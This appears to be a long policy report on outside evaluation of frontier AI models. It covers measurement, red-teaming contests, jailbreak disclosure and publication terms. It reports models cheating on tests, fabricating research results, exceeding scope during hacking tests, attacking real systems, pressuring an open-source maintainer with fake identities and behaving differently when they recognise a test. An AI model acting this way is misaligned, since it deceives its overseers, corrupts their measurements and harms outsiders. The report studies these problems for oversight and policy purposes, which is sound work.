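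Sol's figures were much further apart, probably because of which tasks it cheated on. When METR excluded the runs in which Sol cheated, it had no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. If those runs count as successes, the fitted curve stays high across the longest tasks, so METR has to extend it far beyond them to find where it drops to 50 per cent. METR considers its tasks reliable only up to about 16 hours.

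The best way to score cheating depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who wants software that works should count it as failure. But a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so this rule can underestimate its ability. For someone worried about hacking, a model breaking into the test is some evidence that it can hack.

METR had chosen its usual rule long before it saw Sol, which kept it from picking a convenient figure but did not make the figure reliable. A good specification should therefore also include a condition for abandoning the measurement, such as an estimate that more than doubles under another reasonable scoring rule. Better still, the evaluator could fix the bugs and rerun the affected tasks. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so those might be worth rewriting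 too. This work takes time that an evaluator may not have before release.

METR still judged from other evidence that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. That judgment may well be right, but the time-horizon test did not establish it.

### Claude Mythos 5 and harder tasks

When METR tested Claude Mythos 5 earlier that month, the problem was task difficulty rather than cheating. Too few of the 38 hard software tasks METR chose were beyond the model's ability, and an evaluator needs such tasks to put an upper limit on that ability. Mythos 5 generally did better on the 38 tasks than an early version of Mythos Preview, and solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved.

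The failures METR did see were of another kind. Mythos 5 sometimes misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks, and on a separate, more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR thought its results were consistent with a model roughly on trend, and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic supported this view. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate" frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This was a judgement, because the evaluation had not measured a limit to the model's abilities. METR wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

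Longer tasks are one remedy, but each one makes the human baseline more expensive. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warned in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks and had often had to guess how long people would need for them. METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements with tasks that they estimated would take people far longer. They also added more open-ended tasks, which software can't score automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the staff found none useful. In the other, models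 scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These tasks are closer to the work that matters for automating research, but they rely on expert opinion instead of an automatic check, and the results are harder to summarise. METR rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A model can apparently clear that bar without producing anything METR's staff would use. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

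Results from real work suggest that the gap between the two kinds of task is large. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its general capabilities index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with company data on everyday use. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison does not fully support Naam's title, because his benchmark figures are extrapolations and everyday work is messier than METR's tasks. Both sets of figures could be roughly right about different things. But a time horizon is probably a very poor forecast of what a model will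 do in an office.

### Weak elicitation

Poor elicitation causes the opposite error, in which a capable model gets a low score. A model may score low because it lacks the ability, but also because the harness limited it, it ran out of its token budget, it refused, or it underperformed on purpose. An evaluator has to rule out the other explanations before reporting that a model can't do something.

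In 2025, METR tried to determine whether GPT-5 was strategically underperforming in tests. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI to review the model's reasoning and judged that the model probably was not. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading, but that part of the evidence came from the developer.

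Some checks on a result take few resources. The evaluator can run an older model in the new harness, and if it scores below its best published result, the harness is probably at fault. The evaluator can also run the new model in the developer's own harness and report the higher of the two scores. Testing at several budgets shows whether the model has reached its limit. If its score is still rising at the largest budget, that score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. In the hypothetical hacking test, five attempts of 20 million tokens might not be enough, and retesting the model on ten of the flaws with four times the budget would help show whether that is so.

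### Testing ability and testing conduct

Tests of conduct, meaning what a model tends to do, need almost the opposite conditions from tests of ability. To measure ability, testers remove the safeguards, give the model good tools and encourage it to succeed by any permitted route. To measure conduct, they need the version and safeguards that people will actually use, and ordinary instructions. They then measure how often the model takes a chance to misbehave that doesn't look like an invitation.

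METR focused on Sol's ability because it considers ability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. But Sol's behavior made the measurement of its ability unreliable, which is a good reason to test both.

OpenAI measured conduct through what it calls deployment simulation, in which the new model responds to real conversations that users had with an earlier model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in about one in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees, Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as making up research results. This method is more realistic than most, but outside evaluators can't repeat it unless the developer shares its users' conversations. It may also miss situations that arise only when people begin to trust a more capable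 model with bigger jobs.

Another OpenAI test measures whether a model goes beyond its assigned scope when a hacking task is very hard or impossible. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post relaying OpenAI's figures, reports that Sol did so in 48.2 per cent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0.0 per cent. But in the AI Security Institute's simulations that September, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

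Both findings can be true because the situations differed. OpenAI built its test after the Hugging Face hack, and a developer that understands a failure well enough to test for it has probably also worked on preventing it. An outside evaluator should therefore test models in several unrelated situations, keep some of them secret from the developer, and report each result separately instead of announcing that a model is well behaved.

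### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a particular problem for conduct tests, which assume that the model behaves the same way outside the test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring this awareness, describes how a model may behave better than it otherwise would because it thinks it is being assessed, or worse because it has worked out that a simulation has no real consequences.

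*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experimental evidence from OpenAI and Apollo Research that a model's awareness of being evaluated changes its behaviour. The model took more covert actions when researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and fewer when they introduced reasoning about being evaluated. If other models respond in the same way, they will look safer than they are in conduct tests they recognise.

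A model's awareness of being tested is difficult to measure. The easiest method is to count how often the model mentions in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo Research found that Sol did this much less than GPT-5.5, as Transformer reported. The count can't show whether Sol was worse at recognising tests or recognised them without saying so. OpenAI's system card warned of the second possibility, and METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in the same model.

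*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers eight experiments on 37 open models from seven families. It examines separately how models detect a test, whether detection changes their safety behaviour, and whether they are responding to superficial features such as question format. It argues that benchmark-based safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. An outside evaluator's report should specify this too, because "the model showed low evaluation awareness" could mean that it couldn't tell tests from real use, that it didn't mention the difference, or that it noticed and behaved the same anyway, and only the last of these gives much reassurance.

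An evaluator can make tests more realistic, or compare the model's behaviour in tests with the developer's records of internal use. It can also run the same task with and without telling the model that it is a test. If the behaviour changes a lot, the test result is a poor guide to ordinary use. If it doesn't change, the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

Whether a model recognises a test matters less when the test measures ability than when it measures behaviour. A model that writes a working exploit has the skill whether or not it thinks the target is real. But a model that recognises a test could still hide an ability.

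### Keeping a test inside its boundary

In July 2026, some of AISI's hacking tests reached real systems. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks to compare the networks. It left the internet connected so that the models could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the intended scope in ten runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

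AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no resulting harm, but some of the activity had begun up to three days earlier. The incident was detected through general security monitoring because AISI had no monitoring designed for the evaluation as it ran.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed a second incident, at the security testing company Irregular. Irregular intended to keep its tests offline and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left the models connected. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. eWeek reported that Anthropic and Meta have also revealed that models reached real organisations during evaluations.

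It is hard to say how much these incidents reveal about the models. AISI had told its agents which simulated networks they could attack, but not what they could do on the internet. In its technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI acknowledges that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going outside the intended scope. However, agents misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed. AISI isn't sure when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, though its report suggests that at one point they recognised they were dealing with the real GitHub, the site where programmers share code.

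Poor containment also makes the measurements less reliable. If a faulty prompt hides the intended solution, a failed run is weak evidence about the model's ability. One of AISI's agents left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Those runs were not independent, so the usual calculations of how many runs a test needs would not apply.

AISI has since promised tighter network controls, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. In August, OpenAI committed to reviewing how it agrees the scope of outside tests and when it allows internet access or lowered safeguards. The review also covers isolation, credential handling, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. OpenAI has introduced stricter isolation and continuous monitoring for its own research, as described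 in SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*.

Such controls make a test less realistic, since real attackers can use the internet. In many cases, evaluators could provide local copies of the tools a model is likely to need, or allow connections only to approved sites. They should add a tenth row to the specification, stating which systems the model may access, who is monitoring it and what will stop the run. If a test can't measure an ability without exposing outsiders to attack, the evaluator should accept a less precise result.

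### What a pass, a fail or an inconclusive result means

In a test for a dangerous ability, a model passes if it stays below the threshold. In the hacking example, it would pass if it exploited 22 of the 60 flaws and the better comparison model exploited 20. A reader could then conclude that this version, with these tools and this budget, was not unusually good at writing exploits. The result would not show that the model was harmless, because both models might be dangerous and the test did not measure the ability to find new flaws. A pass is more convincing if the report shows that extra attempts had stopped raising the score and that testers had checked for refusals and deliberate underperformance.

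A fail supports a firmer conclusion than a pass. If the same model exploited 40 flaws and reviewers confirmed that the exploits were genuine, the result would show that the model could exploit such flaws. But because the testers used a helpful-only version, a separate test of the safeguards would be needed to show whether an ordinary customer could get the same help from the finished product.

A failed conduct test shows that the model will misbehave in at least one situation, although the model may have thought the situation was fictional. A pass is weak evidence of good conduct until evaluators have a better way to deal with models recognizing that they are being tested.

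An inconclusive result should leave readers about as uncertain as before, and they should not treat it as a pass. METR knows a great deal about Sol and Mythos 5, so its judgements about them are useful. But those judgements rest partly on trends and on information from the developers, so a careful report would present them separately from the measurements. The developer and the evaluator could also agree before the test on what will follow an inconclusive result, such as more testing or the safeguards that a fail would require. Otherwise a developer in a hurry will be tempted to proceed as if the model had passed.

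### When a result expires

A finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability goes out of date faster than a finding that it has one, because models gain abilities more often than they lose them. A model that failed to write an exploit in June may manage it in August, even if the developer hasn't changed the model. A better harness improved GPT-5.5's performance on hacking tasks, and a larger budget can have the same effect. A model therefore needs a new test after substantial further training or when it gets much better tools. If the developer weakens the safeguards or opens the model to many more people, evaluators should test the safeguards again, but they can keep the old measurement of ability.

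Results from conduct tests go out of date the fastest. The contrast between Sol and Astra suggests that behaviour can change greatly from one model to the next, sometimes in different directions on different tests. Any new round of reinforcement learning is a good reason to repeat at least some of the conduct tests.

Claims that compare models also go out of date as competing models improve. A model described as "unusually good at attacking software" may no longer be unusual once another developer releases a better one. Time horizons are doubling about every four months, so a comparison made in spring is of little use by autumn. An evaluator can help readers by including in the report the model version tested, an expiry date, and the changes that would invalidate the result sooner.

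## Volunteer testers and what they cannot replace

Thousands of people test AI models without an official role or any agreement with the developer. Some rerun published benchmarks to check the scores. Others hunt for jailbreaks and post them on social media, enter red-teaming contests, or do academic research through ordinary customer accounts. They are volunteers in the sense that none of them has to test a particular model by a particular date, though contest winners get prize money and academics draw salaries.

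Volunteers are cheap and numerous, and developers don't select them. If volunteers could do the work of a permanent testing body, there would be little reason to pay for one.

### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, the chief executive of the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that he had trained further. VentureBeat reported that he called it the world's top open-source model based on benchmark scores he had published. The weights were public, so anyone with enough computing power could repeat the tests.

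Two days later Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, reported its own test of Reflection 70B on MMLU, a common multiple-choice test. The model scored no better than the older Llama 3 70B and significantly worse than the model Shumer had started from. According to VentureBeat, Shumer responded the same day that something had gone wrong with the weights during the upload to Hugging Face.

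Artificial Analysis then tested the model through a private API. The model did impressively, though not as well as Shumer had claimed. But Artificial Analysis could not verify what it was testing, according to its statement, which Enigrand reposted in the Hugging Face discussion *Third party evaluation on this so-called "LLM"*. A later public version did significantly worse. Shumer apologised, and The Decoder (2024) cited the affair as a reason for careful independent verification.

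The first check took only two days because the weights were public. Once Artificial Analysis had to use an API, it had to rely on the developer to say which model was answering, much as an evaluator testing an unreleased model does. A short confirmation test on the public product would reveal any large difference between it and the model behind the API. Volunteers could run that test as well as a permanent testing body could, if the body were willing to publish the tasks and not use them again.

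### Mass events and paid contests

In August 2023 the hacker convention DEF CON held a public contest to make chatbots misbehave. Eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, supplied models, according to the organisers' Business Wire announcement, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* reports that each of the 2,244 participants had 50 minutes with a randomly chosen model. They sent 164,208 messages, about 73 each.

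ITPro Today reported that the contest produced 2,702 submissions. Contestants found it rather hard to trick the chatbots into breaking their own rules, but easy to get them to state falsehoods. That is a useful finding about ordinary use, and a small team of weapons specialists might never have looked for it. It is much less informative about determined attackers, who can spend longer than the 50 minutes contestants had.

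The final report came out in 2024, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). A developer deciding whether to release a model couldn't have waited that long.

A much larger contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. AISI and the security startup Gray Swan invited the public to attack AI agents built on 22 models, whose names they kept secret, and try to produce 44 specific harmful behaviours. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000, about one in 29, were successful "breaks" (Gray Swan, 2025). The prizes totalled $171,800, or $2.77 per break, and it's hard to see how a professional red team could match that price.

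However, many of the 62,000 breaks were probably the same few tricks with different wording. Contestants also have a reason to focus on whatever pays best, so the rate depends partly on the prize rules and on who takes part. Skill also varies widely. In contest figures that Gray Swan published in December 2026, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants had managed at least one break.

### How volunteers compare with institutions

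| | Volunteers | Institutional evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours or days, but only after release | Usually a week or more, but can start before release |
| Breadth | Many people, languages and everyday uses; popular models get most of the attention | A few specialists working on risks chosen in advance |
| Access before release | Almost none | Whatever the developer agrees to |
| Hazardous expertise | Uneven, with no safe way to check a dangerous answer | Specialist staff or contractors |
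| Repeatability | Often poor, because products change and people don't record their methods | Better, with a known version and a written procedure |
| Confidentiality | Up to the individual | Contracts and secure systems |
| Legal protection | Depends on the developer's terms | Usually in the contract |
| Right to an answer | Seldom any | Sometimes in the contract |

Having many volunteers does not guarantee broad coverage, because nobody assigns what they test. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) observed that most independent research of this kind concerned models from just two companies, OpenAI and Meta. It also raised the concern that researchers were choosing harmless topics to avoid trouble. A model that few volunteers find interesting could easily go unexamined for months, even if it had a serious flaw.

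Expertise matters most when someone has to judge how bad a finding is. A person who gets a chemical recipe from a chatbot usually can't tell whether it would work, and shouldn't try it. Even specialists can disagree. In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the American government had the company withdraw it over a jailbreak Amazon had found. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), the jailbreak let the model write proofs of concept, short programs that demonstrate a security flaw. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had seen a copy of the findings and wrote that the prompts supported defensive work. Anthropic said other models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same.

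Moussouris showed how useful an informed outsider can be, but she could give only an opinion. A permanent testing body could have run the same prompts on Fable 5 and several rival models and reported within days whether Fable 5 provided anything the others did not. The government or Amazon would probably have had to share the prompts.

Volunteers also have no shared rule about what to keep secret. Longpre called the situation "a little bit of the Wild West" in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, because some people post their jailbreaks on social media, where criminals can read them. Institutional evaluators increasingly publish their disclosure rules. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, promises developers advance notice of serious security flaws, including jailbreaks that work on almost any request, and puts most problems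 with a model's behaviour in a separate category.

### Protection from lawsuits and bans

Jailbreaking a model usually breaks the developer's terms of service. Longpre and his co-authors knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended. They proposed that developers make two promises to good-faith researchers.

A legal safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue researchers. Without it, American developers could try to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking, or under a section of copyright law on getting around technical protections. A technical safe harbour is a promise not to penalise researchers' accounts, and to offer a transparent appeal if the developer restricts one by mistake.

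In return, researchers follow published rules. They report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The protection depends on how they behave, so a hobbyist can qualify as easily as a professor. Longpre and colleagues consider it essential that the developer is not the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic were the only judges under their policies at the time.

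In such a safe harbour, a company can promise not to sue, but it can't promise that prosecutors won't bring charges. Producing some material, such as sexual images of children, can be a crime whatever the purpose. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would stop charging good-faith security researchers, but the chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, told CyberScoop that the company doubts this covers all AI research.

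The technical promise is harder to keep than the legal one. A court can examine someone's conduct afterwards, but a developer has to decide whether to block an account while the person is asking about nerve agents, and a researcher's prompts may look exactly like a terrorist's. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could vet researchers beforehand, give them traceable accounts and be responsible for any misuse. This is sensible, though it brings back some of the gatekeeping the proposal was meant to remove.

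### One report for many developers

A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, but the person who finds it may have to tell each developer separately. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarised a plan by 34 authors to fix this. Researchers would fill in a standard report giving the system, the time, the policy violated and the steps to reproduce the flaw, ideally with a figure for how often it appears. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass the report to every affected company and, after a delay, to the public.

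In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. After consulting 49 experts, the team built an open-source tool with six required questions. It produces a single report that many organisations can read.

The tool went public as a demonstration in July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, acknowledged that it could so far deliver reports to only a few organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all helped to develop it, but this commits them to very little.

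### What developers have adopted

OpenAI was the first company to act. After reading a draft of the 2024 paper, it extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though the paper described the scope as still ambiguous.

As of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Both paid for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But researchers had to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept the company's own grading. They also couldn't publish anything without the company's consent, even after it had fixed the flaw.

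Anthropic's newer programme, for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking, is much closer to what Longpre and his co-authors wanted. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic has also published a draft scale for grading how severe a jailbreak is. The programme doesn't pay testers, though, and it covers one kind of risk in one model.

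Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google argues that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it relies on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The buttons also give users nowhere to describe a jailbreak method.

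Barton-Cooper had tried the route that xAI offered. In October 2025 he emailed the company about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release, reports that companies do listen to him. But they dispute how severe his findings are and don't guarantee to act on them, so institutional status helps a tester get heard but does little to ensure that companies act.

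In January 2026 HackerOne launched a broader scheme that could help, a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can display on their profiles (HackerOne, 2026). According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI and Anthropic have tended to keep tighter control of their own programmes.

The other scheme is the European *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Companies that sign it promise not to retaliate legally or technically against independent external evaluators who follow certain rules, and in most cases can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. But the promise appears in a passage about evaluators whom the company has selected and given free access, so someone with an ordinary subscription probably can't rely on it. The non-profit Partnership on AI has asked for robust safe harbour provisions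 in future versions.

### Gray Swan's tracker

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. It covers recent models quickly, including Gemini 4 Neon, which Google had released less than two weeks before the launch. The work is professional, with written methods and private test questions, but Gray Swan tests models as they come out and does not need to be invited in beforehand.

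*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary jobs. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Two Google models released six days apart, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 18.6 and 8.0 per cent. Customers can use such figures to choose a model, and no developer had to agree to the comparison.

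Jailbreak attempts seeking help with chemical weapons got past Astra's safeguards 1.4 per cent of the time and Neon's 5.7 per cent, but attackers can try more than once. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have a 51 per cent chance of at least one success against Astra and a 95 per cent chance against Neon. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only rough guides. A successful jailbreak also doesn't show that the model's answer would help anyone build a weapon.

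The tracker has the usual limits of testing after release, and it can't include tests that need company documents or a helpful-only version of a model. But it could take over much of the routine comparison of released products, so that a permanent testing body could concentrate on work that needs private access.

### Bringing volunteers into official testing

Gray Swan already combines the two kinds of testing. Its contests supply new attacks, and its staff turn them into benchmarks they can run on every model. A permanent testing body could do the same, with the public finding new attacks and specialists checking which of those attacks matter.

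**A vetted reserve** would go further, with the body screening skilled volunteers in advance, training them and calling on them when a model arrived. They could add languages and professions that the permanent staff lacked, but they would not add many hours unless they committed to more than is usual now. Some members of OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers work as little as five to ten hours a year. One search for a 0.1 per cent behaviour takes about 1,000 hours of transcript reading, which would use up the whole year's time of 100 reservists working ten hours each.

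A large reserve is also more likely to leak. If each of 100 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking something, the chance of at least one leak would be 63 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for ten people. The 1 per cent figure is made up, but the risk grows with the size of the group. That is a reason to give helpful-only versions and other dangerous material to a small, paid group and use the larger reserve for the ordinary product, which will soon be public anyway.

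Shared tasks carry less risk. At DEF CON in 2024, all participants used Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, to report flaws in a single model, according to CSET (2024). When everyone uses the same tools, a professional can rerun an amateur's result without guessing how they got it. A permanent body could publish its harness and retired tasks while keeping its current tasks secret. Volunteers could then check its past results and might well find bugs in its tests.

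**A common route for reports** is the most urgent of the three, because researchers who find a dangerous jailbreak today may have nobody to tell. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would grade each report, notify all the affected developers at once, and coordinate publication after a limited delay. They model it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for software flaws since 1988. The work would need proper funding. Reading the 62,000 breaks from the 2025 contest as separate reports, at five minutes each, would have taken one person about three years, so most of the sorting would have to be automatic, with experts handling the serious cases.

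It might be better for the clearinghouse and the testing body to be separate. A jailbreak reported after release may show that the testing body missed something, and the body would be as tempted as a developer to call the jailbreak minor.

### Would an official body crowd out its critics?

A developer with an official evaluator might see less reason to tolerate other testers. It could refer journalists to the official report, close its other testing programmes and treat uninvited testers as a nuisance. Funders might also decide that the problem was already being dealt with.

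Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that evaluation on the developers' terms, including the recent move to embed evaluators, encourages a narrow view of the purpose of testing. Such testing, they say, concentrates on catastrophic risks in the model itself and gives less attention to what happens when an employer or a hospital uses the model. Some of them belong to Humane Intelligence, which helped to organise the DEF CON contest, so they have a stake in broader public testing. But the Center for Democracy and Technology also worries about neglecting the harms that affect people most.

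The 2025 contest is some evidence that an official body would not crowd out volunteers, since AISI, an official body, helped provide 22 models for them to attack and money for those who succeeded. An official body also can't easily stop people from testing a product they have paid for. A developer can stop them by suspending their accounts, but it could do that before any official body existed.

A reserve poses a more serious danger, because it would recruit the best volunteers and bind them to secrecy. Someone who has signed a broad non-disclosure agreement may no longer feel free to criticise the released model, even if they rely only on what any customer can see. The agreement should cover only what the tester learned through private access, and should end for each finding once the developer has had a set time to fix it. Safe harbour should never depend on membership, so that people who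 refuse to join can keep testing without asking permission.

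## Publishing the findings and acting on them

Institutional evaluators also sign confidentiality agreements, and the wording largely determines what the public learns from a test. A developer that hands over training records or scores for unreleased models has a fair reason to check the report for trade secrets. But it could also use that review to remove a finding it doesn't want published.

### Who controls the report

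METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the results. Both sides informally understood that the review was to check for confidential information, not to approve conclusions about risk. METR reports that it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone after the review. It can also freely publish the parts of the evaluation that relied only on now-public information. But OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

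An informal understanding lasts only as long as both sides want it to. To its credit, OpenAI let METR report an unusually high rate of cheating, but METR's main conclusion was that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. Nobody knows how the review would have gone if METR had found a reason to stop the launch.

Anthropic's older terms gave it at least as much control. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, disclosed that Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but kept all their conclusions.

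The terms that Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 are better. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can still require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic decides what falls into each category. Suppose one category is "training methods", and METR discovers that a training run rewarded the model for hiding its reasoning. That finding is about training methods, so a developer that interprets the category broadly could remove nearly as much as it could with a veto. An outside arbitrator, bound by the same confidentiality rules, could settle such disputes within days.

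Apollo Research's November agreement with OpenAI covers two reports. One is on training incentives, and the other is on evaluations, internal use and whether anyone would detect subversion. According to Apollo's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request them simply because a finding is unfavourable.

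Apollo also needs support for anything it learns by talking to employees before it can publish it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week during training. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently, perhaps by finding the gap in the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

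The rule has a sensible purpose, because a remark over lunch may be wrong or out of date. But to ask for an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard, and the company may work out who said it. An employee with something embarrassing to report might therefore keep quiet. Direct access to logs would reduce this problem, because Apollo could confirm a remark without asking the company.

| | OpenAI and METR, on GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic's October terms for METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
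|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer block a finding? | Yes, if it depends on non-public information | No | It can withhold an attestation, which blocks a finding that rests only on employees' statements |
| What can it remove? | Non-public information | Information in predefined categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
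| Who speaks for the staff? | Not specified | Not specified | OpenAI, through attestations, unless Apollo has independent support |

These terms followed a dispute. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. Yet both companies had sought significant control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Another person said that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies consider crucial intellectual property.

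According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October the companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators published. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models work.

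A newly founded testing body would presumably count as a new firm, even if its staff were experienced. The companies were also discussing a ban on evaluators working inside two of them at once. That would protect trade secrets but make it harder for a permanent body to compare models from different developers, and being able to make those comparisons is one of the best reasons to have such a body.

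### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's November assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic shows how much a developer can remove without a veto. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the predefined categories in the October terms. METR had started the work in August, before Anthropic announced those terms.

The assessment took 11 weeks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic could decline individual requests, but that METR received more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

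Most of the METR team judged that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Part of the evidence is public. Scores on Anthropic's capability index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects uncertainty about each model's score, but not about which models to include. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Adding models from other developers reduced the estimate to 1.4.

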